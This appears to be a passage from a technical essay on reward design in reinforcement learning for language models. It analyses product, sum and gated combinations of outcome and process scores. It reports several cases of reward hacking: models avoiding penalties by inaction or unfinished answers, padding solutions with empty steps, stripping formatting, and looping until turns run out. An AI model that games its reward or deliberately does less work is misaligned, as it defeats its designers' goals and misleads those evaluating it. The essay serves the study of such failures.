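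Trade-R1 gives good evidence that r × s is a poor reward for this task, but weaker evidence that the model learned to anticipate losses and write worse reasons when it expected one.

### Avoiding the penalty by doing nothing

In penalty evasion, the portfolio loses just as much money. Policies can also escape a penalty by avoiding whatever triggers it, often by doing less of the task. This can happen under any reward that includes a penalty, even one that subtracts it, so these cases aren't evidence about the effect of multiplication.

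*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes reinforcement learning agents that learned to die on purpose in the video game Road Runner. They died at a precise moment so that they could repeat part of the first level, where they scored more points than on the harder second level.

In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) study a version of the problem in agents that act for people, for instance by phoning a bank. Some rules for such an agent, such as not calling outside business hours, have little to do with whether it succeeds. A program checks each action against the rules, subtracts a penalty for a forbidden action and adds a credit for a required one. If the penalties were the whole reward, the best possible total would be zero, and an agent could get it by never acting. Li and Shi call this the *inaction trap*.

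Li and Shi tested it on mathematical theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on five different reward signals, three times each. One signal was only a penalty for steps that Lean rejected. Success fell to almost zero in all three runs, since a model that attempts no steps makes no errors. When they added a credit for progress to the penalty, two runs still collapsed and the third reached perfect success. The three signals without a penalty worked in every run. Li and Shi caution that the exact numbers were noisy at this scale, and they rely only on which signals kept working.

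Adding an outcome reward does not fully remove the danger, because GRPO compares rollouts within a group. Suppose all four rollouts in a group fail a task, and they break the rules zero, one, two and three times. Their outcome rewards are equal, so the penalties alone determine which rollouts become more likely. If the rollout with no violations did nothing, training moves the policy towards doing nothing. Groups in which every rollout fails are common early in training on hard tasks.

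In a test on airline customer service, Li and Shi gave a 4-billion-parameter model general rules of good procedure, such as confirming before taking a risky action. The easiest way to comply was to take no risky actions, and within a few training steps the model stopped acting. They then switched to rules that a successful agent has to follow anyway, such as looking up a reservation before changing it. The model no longer stopped acting, but it still did no better than when trained on outcomes alone.

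Penalties need not make an agent passive. In another experiment, Li and Shi combined a penalty for destructive computer commands with an outcome reward, credits for good actions and some demonstrations of correct behaviour. Over five runs, violations fell from 3.7 per episode with outcome-only training to 0.7 with the combination, and productive actions rose from about 4 to 13. The model succeeded at the task only about a tenth of the time under either reward, too rarely to show whether the combination helped or hurt task performance.

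### Leaving answers unfinished

A penalty for wrong answers creates a similar incentive when a model can fail to answer. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems within a limit of about 4,000 tokens. A response that reached the limit before giving an answer earned 0. Their basic reward gave 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the alternatives gave wrong answers −1 or −0.25.

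Chen and Li work out when an unfinished response gains from this. Let p_R and p_W be the chances of a right and a wrong answer to a given problem, let λ be the size of the penalty, and let G be the number of rollouts in a group. They use a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by its standard deviation. The expected advantage of an unfinished response is then

((G − 1)/G) × (λp_W − p_R)

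An unfinished response has a positive expected advantage when the fraction of submitted answers that are right is below λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is one half for λ = 1 and one fifth for λ = 0.25, the same as for explicit abstention. If wrong answers earn 0, then λ = 0 and the expected advantage is never positive.

Fewer attempts also mean fewer chances to improve. Chen and Li use a simplified model of this process to track how often the policy attempts a problem and how often its attempts succeed. In one example, the penalty is 1, attempts initially succeed 20 per cent of the time, and the policy learns to solve problems half as fast as it learns whether to attempt them. If the policy starts by attempting half of the problems, its success rate improves fast enough for the attempt rate to recover, and both rates eventually approach 100 per cent. If it starts by attempting a quarter, attempts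 die out while the success rate is still only 31 per cent. The threshold between these outcomes is a starting attempt rate of 36 per cent.

The table shows their results on 500 test problems. The untrained model had the same token limit. The last column includes a few responses that failed for other reasons, such as an invalid format.

| Reward for a wrong answer | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No valid answer (%) |
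|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 28.6 | 10.6 | 60.8 |
| 0 | 41.4 | 18.9 | 39.7 |
| −0.25 | 33.8 | 15.6 | 50.6 |
| −1 | 29.4 | 10.2 | 60.4 |

Compared with the basic reward, a penalty of 1 nearly halved the wrong answers, but it also removed more than a quarter of the right ones. The limit cut off 58.2 per cent of responses, compared with 36.1 per cent without a penalty. On a second set of harder problems, the share cut off also rose, from 36.2 to 52.7 per cent.

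The penalty seems to have stopped the model from learning to finish its answers. The model trained with a penalty of 1 gave almost exactly the same mix of right, wrong and missing answers as the untrained model. Its cut-off share barely moved during training, from 64.9 per cent in the first ten updates to 62.7 per cent in the last ten, while it fell to 47.3 per cent in a run without a penalty. These results are closer to Chen and Li's account of lost learning opportunities than to a model learning the deliberate-looking trick of running out of space.

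The incentive must also have varied between problems. About 73 per cent of the untrained model's submitted answers were right, well above the threshold of one half, so unfinished responses had a positive expected advantage only on harder problems. Each penalty had only one training run, although the share of responses that were cut off rose with the size of the penalty on both sets of problems.

Chen and Li also gave one version an explicit option to decline, again with a penalty of 1 for errors. It declined only 0.6 per cent of the main test problems and 10 per cent of the harder ones, and the token limit still cut off about 44 per cent of its responses on each set. Declining and running out of tokens both earned 0, so the reward gave the model no reason to prefer declining, which saves the user time.

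### Blank pages and missing tables

Designers can also find escapes of this kind before training by checking how a reward would rank different outputs. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (Rangapur, Jimeno Yepes and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns images of document pages into text. Its reward has 34 parts, 12 of which penalize faults such as repetition or unfinished tables. The team tested every part on made-up outputs before using it.

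One problem was that the model transcribed only part of some pages. Rangapur and colleagues warn that penalizing short output to prevent this can rank an empty page above one with half of the text. They do not give the arithmetic, but a simple case shows how this could happen. Suppose the penalty reaches its maximum at half a page. The half page and the empty page then receive the same penalty for length, but the half page can also be penalized for faults in its text, such as a table that breaks off. If those additional penalties exceed the credit for its correct text, the empty page receives the higher reward.

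Similarly, when unfinished tables are penalized, a model can score better by omitting a table than by leaving it unfinished, so the team's version also checks whether the output contains far fewer rows than the original. An empty answer originally received a quarter of the total score because parts of the reward returned a middle value when they had nothing to compare. The team changed that value to zero.

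The designers found these faults by checking the reward, and the report does not describe a model that learned to exploit them. In one training run, however, a model learned to avoid a penalty. The team had rescaled each part of the reward to vary equally within a group, which gave the penalties as much influence as the scores they were supposed to protect. The model removed bold, italics and other formatting, so the penalty for excess formatting no longer applied. Its formatting score collapsed and its overall score fell. The team did not use this rescaling for the final model.

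Rangapur and colleagues discourage short output with a multiplier that reduces the credit for correct content when the output is much shorter than the original. If the original has 5,000 characters, an output of 2,500 keeps about 91 per cent of its credit. An empty output has no credit to multiply, so it gets zero for content and cannot score higher than a partial transcription on that part of the reward. The multiplier applies only to seven content scores, none of which can be negative. If it also applied to the penalties, a model could reduce its penalties for other faults by writing less.

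## Adding the scores, and what reward-shaping theory guarantees

Adding the two scores removes penalty evasion, because a higher process score s raises the total r + λs by the same amount whatever the outcome reward r. Suppose the weight λ is 0.5, outcomes score +1 or −1, and process scores are again 0.9 for good work and 0.2 for poor work. A right answer then earns 1.45 with good work and 1.10 with poor work. A wrong answer earns −0.55 with good work and −0.90 with poor work, so good work now earns more even when the answer is wrong.

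The zero point stops mattering as well, because a constant added to every outcome reward cancels out under GRPO, but the scale of r now matters. Suppose a designer sets λ = 2 for the stock-picking model, so that improving s from 0.2 to 0.9 adds 1.4 to the reward. If r is in percentage points, that equals the reward for 1.4 points of return. If r is recorded as a fraction, with a 4 per cent loss as −0.04, it equals the reward for 140 points of return, and the choice of shares barely affects the total. With the product, multiplying r by a positive constant is harmless, but adding a constant to it is not.

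Adding the scores worked well in Trade-R1, probably because the stock-picking policy could give better reasons without giving up much success. Adding becomes risky when a policy has to give up some success to get a better process score.

### Process points can pay for failure

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, a policy with success rate p and average process score s has an expected reward of p + λs. Suppose one policy gets 30 per cent of questions right with an average process score of 0.4. Another gets 15 per cent right with an average score of 0.9, perhaps because it documents every step so thoroughly that it often runs out of space before it answers.

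| Policy | Outcome only | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate 0.30, s = 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Success rate 0.15, s = 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0.5, the policy that succeeds half as often earns the higher reward. The two policies tie at λ = 0.3.

If λ is smaller than the gap between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer, which is 1 here, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. With λ = 0.5, for example, right answers earn at least 1 and wrong answers at most 0.5. This guarantee covers only comparisons between finished answers. During training, a policy changes its chance of producing a right answer rather than choosing one directly, and training favours whatever raises the average reward.

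Over 100 questions, the first policy scores 1.2 on each of its 30 right answers and 0.2 on each of its 70 wrong ones, for a total of 50. The second policy scores 1.45 on each of its 15 right answers and 0.45 on each of its 85 wrong ones, for a total of 60. The second policy scores 14.25 points less than the first on right answers but 24.25 more on wrong ones.

A change that raises s by Δs and lowers p by Δp increases the expected reward whenever λΔs is greater than Δp. This can happen at any positive λ, and it happens most easily on the hardest questions, where the policy has little expected outcome reward to lose. For example, if λ is 0.1 and the policy solves a question 2 per cent of the time, raising s by 0.25 adds 0.025 to the expected reward, which is more than the 0.02 the policy would lose by never solving the question.

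Multiplying outcomes of 0 and 1 by the process score only partly prevents this exchange. If s is the same for right and wrong answers, the product is 0.12 for the first policy and 0.135 for the second, so the second still gets the higher reward. However, a policy that never succeeds gets 0 under the product, while it can get as much as λ under the sum.

### A bicycle that went in circles

Researchers met this problem long before they trained language models this way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An agent that starts by moving at random rarely reaches a distant goal, so a reward for arriving teaches it little at first. Adding smaller rewards along the way is called *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal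 but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, gives a numerical example. A bicycle moves between four places on the way to a goal. Each move loses 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 100. The designer then adds 3 points for every move toward the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 point. The bicycle can repeat this forever and eventually earn more than it would by reaching the goal.

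The remedy is to subtract on the return trip what the outward trip earned. Klassen gives the four places the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and rewards each move with the new place's value minus the old one's. A move forward still adds 3, but a move back now subtracts 3. Going forward and back therefore loses 2 points in total, just as it did without the added rewards.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

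Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. They describe a task as a set of states. In each state the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state. The designer may choose any function Φ that assigns a number to every state, called its *potential*, and add this term to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

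F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In this formula, s and s′ are states, not process scores. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1, and values below 1 make later rewards count for less. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best.

The reason is easiest to see by adding up the terms over one attempt. Let Φ₀ be the potential of the starting state, Φ₁ that of the next, and Φₙ that of the last. The total discounted addition is

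(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + … = γⁿΦₙ − Φ₀

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels (this is called a telescoping sum). If the last state has a potential of zero, only −Φ₀ remains. The agent does not choose where it starts, so every course of action gains or loses the same amount.

The same cancellation works from any point partway through an attempt. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Shaping changes this to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The value of every action in a state shifts by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. Klassen points out that the identity holds for every policy, not only the best one, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal.

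Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. Such a bonus may still be harmless, but its form alone doesn't guarantee that.

The condition on the last state is easy to break. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that shifting a potential by a constant can help an agent learn faster, since the benefit of shaping depends on the size of the task's own rewards and on the agent's initial estimates. But they warn that end states must keep a potential of zero, because otherwise the shift can change the best policy. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy stays the same, so a potential can meet its conditions and still do little to help the agent find that policy.

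### Why a bonus at the end of an answer has no such guarantee

Applying the theorem to a language model requires defining its states. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual definitions, in which the state is the prompt plus the text written so far and the action is the next token. The reward usually arrives only at the end, and γ is usually 1. A finished answer is therefore an end state, so its potential must be zero.

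Any potential-based addition then sums to −Φ₀, which depends only on the prompt. A bonus of λ times the process score does not have this property, because two answers to the same prompt can have different scores. Setting the potential of each finished answer equal to its bonus would not fix this. The sum would be the bonus minus Φ₀, which still varies between answers, and the change would break the condition that finished answers have zero potential.

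Under ordinary GRPO, a bonus that satisfied the theorem would have no effect, because it would add the same number to every answer in the group and subtracting the mean would remove it. Potential-based shaping is useful only when the algorithm gives separate credit to different parts of an answer, so that a good early step can be rewarded before the outcome is known.

The guarantee is useful when the process score is only a hint about how to find right answers. Such a score should not change which policy is best, so a potential is the right tool. But an investor may want accurate reasons even when they do not improve the return. The score should then change which policy is best, and λ, which the theorem does not determine, expresses how much success the designer would give up for better work.

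Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found a language model exploiting its reward much like the bicycle that rode in circles. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems using PPO, an older relative of GRPO that can reward individual steps. The total reward was the sum of a process reward model's scores for every step, plus a reward for a correct answer. The model learned to write many short, empty steps, some only a word or an emoji. In one example, it collected 146 points, though a correct answer was worth only 5.

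The model answered 24.9 per cent of the test problems correctly before training, but only 11.2 per cent after one pass through the training data. A model trained on correct answers alone reached 30.6 per cent. A length penalty did not reliably fix the problem. When the team added empty steps to correct solutions, some of the padded versions still had higher totals than the originals, even with a constant penalty per step.

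One of their remedies, Delta, replaces each step's score with the difference between its score and the next one's. The differences telescope, so the process rewards for a whole solution add up to the score of the first step, however many steps follow. This is not quite potential-based shaping, because the policy writes the first step and can improve that step's score. But padding a solution with extra steps no longer increases its reward. Accuracy was 30.7 per cent with Delta alone and 31.4 per cent with Delta and a cap on each step's score. The change in form clearly prevented the collapse, but it is much less clear that the model then learned anything from the process scores, since the gain over rewarding correct answers alone was less than one percentage point.

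Averaging the step scores would also have stopped padding from increasing the reward without limit. With an average between 0 and 1, a policy can still get more reward by giving up success, as in the example with λ = 0.5, but it can gain at most λ that way.

### The product as a shaping term

The product of an outcome reward and a process score looks quite different from a bonus, but simple algebra turns it into one:

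r × s = r + r(s − 1)

Here s is again the process score. The first term is the reward for the outcome, and the second is what multiplication adds to it. Since s is at most 1, s − 1 is zero or negative. If r is positive, the added term penalizes imperfect work. If r is negative, the added term is a bonus for imperfect work, because both of its factors are negative, and the bonus grows as the work gets worse.

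For a portfolio that beats the index by 4 points, the added term is −0.4 when s = 0.9 and −3.2 when s = 0.2. For one that trails by 4 points, it is +0.4 and +3.2 respectively. A designer who wrote down this bonus as 3.2 points for poor reasons and 0.4 for good ones would notice the mistake at once, but it is harder to see in the compact form r × s.

The additive reward r + λs has nearly the same form as the product rs. Subtracting the constant λ gives r + λ(s − 1) and doesn't change how answers compare with each other. The product equals r + r(s − 1), so it is an additive reward with the outcome r as the weight λ, and that weight is negative on a loss.

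Neither added term is potential-based, so either can change which policy is best. A fixed positive λ always shifts the best policy towards better process scores, but the policy may give up too much outcome reward to get them. When the weight is r, the term rewards higher process scores if the outcome is positive and lower ones if it is negative.

### When the added scores crowded out the task

Designers who add process scores usually add several. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a small model that answers questions by searching a collection of texts. Its reward was a weighted sum of five parts. One measured how much the answer overlapped with the correct one, and another measured how well the retrieved passages supported the answer. The other three were penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.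 Every part except the overlap score counted in full whether or not the answer was right.

At about step 500, the model exactly matched the correct answer on around 26.8 per cent of the questions in a separate test. By about step 1,000, its training score had risen to 0.50 and its score for supported answers was around 88 per cent, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9 per cent. At step 1,302, the run collapsed as answers grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

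Verma concludes that the problem was adding the scores, not the weights he gave them, because a model can always earn some combination of easy points without a right answer. In the early results, the reward rose while accuracy fell, which fits his diagnosis well. He replaced the sum with a gate that counts the other parts only to the extent that the answer is correct.

They are weaker evidence that addition caused the final collapse. In a separate set of ablations, a run with an ungated sum did not collapse, though it performed worse than the gated version. A run that rewarded only overlap with the correct answer did collapse, and Verma stopped it at about step 600, after the model began flooding the search tool with requests. The process terms may therefore have made training more stable in this system, even though they drew the model away from correct answers.

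A single added term can do similar damage. A length penalty is an additive process score for brevity, and the RecGPT-Mobile team tested one in August 2026. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that predicts a shopper's next search query from their recent activity. The model may write some reasoning first, which takes time and energy on a phone. The team trained several copies from the same starting point with different rewards and compared them after equal amounts of training.

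| Reward | Query quality (%) | Unusable outputs (%) | Answers with written reasoning (%) | Median reasoning length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 65.5 | 8.5 | 92.0 | 52 |
| Quality only | 73.2 | 3.6 | 97.0 | 62 |
| Quality plus a fixed length penalty | 64.8 | 10.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Length penalty only for good answers, above a set length | 74.0 | 3.0 | 97.4 | 42 |

The fixed penalty seemed to work at an early checkpoint, where quality reached 72.8 per cent, almost the level of quality-only training, and the median reasoning length had fallen to 6 tokens. With further training, the share of answers with any written reasoning fell from 72.0 to 0.2 per cent, and quality dropped below that of the starting model.

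The team also examined an intermediate stage at which the reasoning had shrunk to a single token. Deleting that token lowered quality by 11 percentage points, but replacing it with a token shuffled in from elsewhere changed quality by only 0.2 points. The token's content hardly mattered, so it seems to have served only to mark the switch from reasoning to answering.

This is the same exchange as in the two-policy example, with brevity in the role of careful work. The penalty applied equally to answers that were short because the shopper's intention was obvious and answers that were short because the model had guessed. The version in the last row of the table exempted poor answers from the penalty and also allowed some reasoning without penalty, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

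The team's best version reached 78.6 per cent quality with a median of 14 tokens. It multiplies the quality score by a factor that falls as reasoning exceeds a limit set for each question. Multiplication is safe here because the quality score runs from 0 to 1 and is never negative. Unusable outputs earn a fixed −1 that isn't multiplied by the length factor, so the model cannot reduce that penalty by changing how much it writes. This version also adjusts how strongly it discourages length during training and prevents short answers from scoring higher than clearly better ones, so multiplication alone may not explain the improvement.

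### Decaying the process weight

A process score can help early in training and do harm later. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, found both effects in a single run in October 2026. They trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, to edit film trailers. In some tasks the model selected or ordered shots, in others it trimmed them, and in the longest, called Fine Cut, it finished the sound and transitions. The training set had 716 tasks from 43 films, and the test set had 81 from six other films.

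The outcome score, between 0 and 1, came from automatic checks and a judge model that assessed the finished edit. A different judge model scored each of the agent's turns −1, 0 or +1. The team converted both scores into advantages by comparing eight attempts at the same task, then added them, with a weight of λ = 0.5 on the process advantage. Because the two were normalised separately, λ weights how unusual a turn was relative to how unusual the result was, and no longer sets a simple trade-off between process score and success rate.

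Both scores improved until update 30 of 50, after which the process score kept rising while the outcome score fell. The agent had learned to inspect footage, reason at length and check its work, and it did so until it ran out of turns. By the end of training, it used an average of 82 of its 100 available turns.

Zhao and colleagues then tried a version in which λ stays at 0.5 until update 20 and falls to zero by update 30. At update u in that interval, the weight is

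λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

The cube makes it fall quickly at first, to 0.36 after one update and 0.06 after five. This run started from the fixed-weight run's checkpoint at update 20, so the two runs were identical up to that point.

| Training signal | Overall score | Fine Cut score | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.284 | 0.152 | 61.4 | 1.5 |
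| Outcome only | 0.413 | 0.201 | 52.2 | 0.3 |
| Outcome plus process, λ fixed | 0.334 | 0.239 | 165.8 | 44.1 |
| Outcome plus process, λ decayed | 0.447 | 0.293 | 99.5 | 6.2 |

With a fixed weight, 44.1 per cent of attempts hit a limit before the agent had finished, compared with 0.3 per cent under outcome-only training. The judge's rules may partly explain this. A turn that uncovers new information can earn +1, while a routine file operation earns 0, so handing in the work may score lower than inspecting the footage again. This could happen even if the judge made no mistakes, since each inspection may have been reasonable by itself.

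Decaying the weight recovered most of the lost completions and gave the highest overall score. Nearly all of its advantage over outcome-only training came from Fine Cut. On the three shorter kinds of task, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for outcome-only training. Even the fixed weight beat outcome-only training on Fine Cut, perhaps because those attempts mix good and bad turns, and a single score for the result applies equally to both.

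The comparison uses one training run per method, and the team chose the interval for the decay after seeing where the fixed-weight run went wrong. Designers starting a new task would not know in advance when to begin the decay. They could instead track the outcome score separately and lower λ when it stalls, though Zhao and colleagues did not test such a rule.

Decay and potential-based shaping both aim to guide learning without changing the final objective. Potential-based shaping preserves the objective throughout training because its added terms cancel out, whereas decay restores it only once λ reaches zero. No theorem guarantees that the policy can then unlearn behaviors it picked up earlier. In the trailer experiment it mostly could, at least when the decay began ten updates before the outcome score began to fall.

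The opposite risk is that the agent unlearns good habits too. But after 20 more updates on outcomes alone, with the process reward removed, it still looked at about 130 images per attempt, compared with 84 for the agent that had never received process rewards. The habit may have lasted because inspecting footage helps the edit. If careful reasons for a stock pick do not improve the return, training on returns alone gives the model no incentive to keep them, and in Trade-R1 they deteriorated under such training. A designer who wants sound reasons for their own sake would therefore have to keep some reward for them until training ends.

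## Counting process scores only when the answer is correct

A gated reward counts the process score only when the answer is correct, so it can stay in place until the end of training without rewarding good-looking work on failed attempts. Multiplying the outcome reward r by the process score s has the same effect when r can only be 0 or 1, because r × s equals s for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Since a wrong answer never receives a negative reward, the policy has no penalty to avoid.

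*HaPRL* (2026) uses this product to train an agent that gathers visual evidence before it answers a question. One judge model checks the answer, and a second judge scores the search for evidence only if the answer was right. Not scoring failed attempts also saves compute.

### The product and the gated sum

Li, Lou and colleagues, who multiply rewards by a length factor, prove that multiplication and gated addition coincide when outcomes are 0 or 1. Their gated sum is r + λP for a right answer and r for a wrong one, where P is a process term such as a penalty for length. The proof sets the multiplier to S = 1 + λP and checks the two cases:

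- for a wrong answer (r = 0), the gated sum is 0 and the product is 0 × S = 0;
- for a right answer (r = 1), the gated sum is 1 + λP and the product is 1 × S = 1 + λP.

So a multiplier of 0.9 is the same thing as a penalty of 0.1 that applies only to right answers.

If a wrong answer has r = −1, the gated sum is −1 whatever the process score S, while the product is −S, which rises towards zero as the work gets worse. Wherever the designer puts the zero point, a gate prevents the model from reducing its penalty by doing worse work, but the product prevents this only if no outcome is negative.

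### Outcomes between right and wrong

A gate needs a pass-or-fail test, but many outcomes come in degrees. Li, Lou and colleagues faced this problem when training chat models. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, scored each response against a reference response, and an S-shaped function turned the difference into an outcome R between 0 and 1. They compared the product R × S with gated versions that applied the length penalty S − 1 only when R exceeded a threshold.

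Every threshold led to a lower task reward than ordinary GRPO without length control, and the answers became shorter than those of the original model. The product matched ordinary GRPO on reward and still controlled length. The team attributes the thresholds' poor results to the sudden drop in score at the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.25, an answer with R = 0.59 keeps its full score, but a slightly better one with R = 0.61 ends up with 0.36. The product would give them 0.44 and 0.46, so the better answer would still score higher.

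The reward drops at the threshold only because the process term is a penalty. If a gate adds a bonus instead, the reward jumps up there and a better answer never loses reward by passing the threshold, so the experiment provides little evidence about gates of that kind.

The jump may not fully explain the result either. For chat training, the team lists a length-factor strength of α = 0.00133, so an answer of average length loses only about 0.1 per cent of its reward. If the gated versions used the same setting, the jump at the threshold was about 0.001. GRPO can magnify such a small difference when all the answers in a group have nearly the same score, but the comparison does not isolate this effect.

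Verma chose a smooth gate for the search agent whose summed reward had kept rising while its accuracy fell. The outcome is an F1 score, f, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the words of the answer match those of the correct one. The new reward is

f + f × sigmoid(f) × (grounding − penalties)

where sigmoid(f) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ) and the bracket contains the old sum's score for supported answers and its three penalties. The factor f × sigmoid(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.05 at f = 0.1, 0.31 at f = 0.5 and 0.73 for an exact match.

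GRPO uses only the number each rollout receives and never differentiates the reward function. It therefore doesn't need the differentiability that Verma gives as a reason to prefer a smooth gate over a hard one, which would make the reward discontinuous. The smooth gate's advantage is that a nearly right answer earns some credit for grounding, but multiplying by f alone would achieve that too. The sigmoid rises only from 0.5 to 0.73 between f = 0 and f = 1, so the gate is close to a straight line.

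The function also depends on f never being negative. At f = −1 it equals −0.27, so better grounding would lower the reward. An F1 score cannot fall below zero, so the gate is safe for this agent. If a designer reused it with outcomes of +1 and −1, an agent could again evade part of the penalty for a wrong answer by grounding it poorly.

A different problem can arise when the bracket is negative. If the penalties exceed the grounding score by 2, an exact answer earns 1 − 1.46 = −0.46, while a completely wrong one earns 0. The policy could then avoid the penalties by answering incorrectly. An exact answer earns a positive reward only if the bracket is above about −1.37, so the penalty weights still matter.

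### What a right answer earns when the work is poor

Under the plain product, a right answer with s = 0 earns no more than a wrong one. Several designs avoid this by giving every right answer a minimum reward. In *H²R* (2026), which trains models on mathematics, a right answer earns

0.6 + 0.4 × min(1, h/4)

where h measures progress against a set of hints, and a wrong answer earns 0. The paper compares this hard gate with a softer one, which lets some process reward through on wrong answers, and with no gate at all.

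| Gate | Accuracy (%) | Wrong answers with h of 3 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 45.65 | 0.0 |
| Soft | 41.30 | 18.7 |
| None | 39.13 | 34.2 |

The accuracies equal 21, 19 and 18 right answers out of 46, so the entire difference may come from three questions. The last column shows a much larger effect. *H²R* treats this column as a rate of reward hacking, though a genuine attempt that narrowly missed would also count. These results don't conflict with the success of the product in chat training, because answers there weren't clearly right or wrong, whereas the soft gate in this experiment rewarded answers known to be wrong.

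Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to reason about images. Their process score is the share of the model's steps whose results match steps in a reference solution. The total reward is

0.10 × format + 0.25 × correct + 0.75 × correct × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistent)

Here "steps" is the process score, and the other three terms are 0 or 1. The last term is 1 when the final answer agrees with the result of the last step. If the format is valid, a wrong answer earns 0.10 and a right answer earns between 0.35 and about 1.21.

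The format term sits outside the gate, as it does in *ReCode*. Even with a weight of 0.10, it can have a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight answers in a group are wrong and four have a valid format, those four get advantages of +1 and the rest get −1. This is probably harmless for formatting, which takes the model little effort. A term that competed with the task would be more dangerous outside the gate, because it would be the only training signal in groups where every answer is wrong.

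The matching rule has weaknesses too. It divides by the number of steps the model wrote, so a one-step solution that states the right result gets a full process score. Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge that a valid solution by another route may match few of the reference steps. Their method raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 64.4 per cent on four tests. Their ablations removed two other parts of the training but not the gate, so they do not show how much of the gain came from the gate.

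A gate filters out less luck when guessing is easy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, train models that compare two responses, write a critique and pick the better response. A coin toss would pick correctly half the time, so many right choices may come with bad critiques. To score a critique, a second model lists the points that it should make and labels each one as covered, missing or wrong. With m points covered, u missing and e wrong, the process score is

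q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

If a critique covers two of four points, omits one and gets one wrong, q is 4/7, or about 0.57. Omissions lower this score, so a critique cannot reach the maximum by making only one safe point.

A correct choice earns 1 + λq, where q is the process score. A wrong choice earns 0, and an output in an invalid format earns −1. Because q does not multiply the −1, a higher process score cannot increase the penalty. For any λ of zero or more, every correct choice earns at least 1 more than every wrong one. In an ablation, setting λ to 0 lowered the average over seven benchmarks from 70.3 to 68.2 and raised the share of correct choices with unreliable critiques from 17.1 to 25.8 per cent, so the process score mainly improved the critiques.

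*SCOPE-RL* has a hard gate but no minimum for right answers. A right answer earns its product of factors, in which the score for useful steps is their share of all steps and the factor for errors is 1 − 0.40 × (share of steps that contain errors). The weights for the other kinds of low-value step are 0.05 for mechanical steps, 0.20 for redundant ones and 0.25 for needless backtracking. Take a right solution with ten steps, of which six are useful, two mechanical, one redundant and one wrong. Its reward is

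0.6 × (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96) × 0.45 ≈ 0.25

where 0.45 is the length factor for ten steps.

Every weight is below 1, so no category of bad step can reduce the reward to zero through its own factor. If half of the steps contain errors, the factor for errors is 0.8, whereas a weight of 1 would make it 0.5. However, the share of useful steps can still be zero, in which case a correct answer earns the same as a wrong one.

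### Groups with no right answer

Under GRPO, a group teaches the policy something only if its rewards differ. *SCOPE-RL* works out the variance of the gated reward within a group. If c is the share of right answers, and μ and ν are the mean and variance of their process scores, the variance is

c × ν + c × (1 − c) × μ²

When every answer is right, this leaves ν. When every answer is wrong, it is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

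With eight rollouts per question, all eight fail in about 6 per cent of groups if the policy succeeds 30 per cent of the time. This rises to 66 per cent of groups if the policy succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and 92 per cent if it succeeds 1 per cent of the time. Training on outcomes alone also gets no signal from these groups. Adding the process score to the outcome reward would provide a signal, but that signal can pull the policy away from right answers.

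The gate also gives no credit for good partial work. A proof with an error in its last line gets the same reward as nonsense, and in a group that contains some right answers, training makes both less likely to the same degree. Verma warns that a gate can stall training if the outcome score is near zero on almost every rollout. The suggested remedies are to train on worked examples first, give partial credit, or begin with easier tasks.

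A gate can help even on long tasks. *Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) trains software engineering agents and makes their intermediate rewards conditional on the long-term objective. It reports that the agents completed more tasks.

*SCOPE-RL* deals with hard problems in a first stage. Before training, another model splits each problem into subquestions whose answers a program can check. If fewer than four of eight attempts at the original problem succeed, the policy tries again with the subquestions in the prompt. Half of the reward depends on how many subquestions the policy answers correctly before its first mistake. It earns the other half only if the final answer and all the subanswers are right. With four subquestions, a policy that gets the first three right and misses the fourth earns 0.375. The second stage returns to the original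 problems and applies the gated reward.

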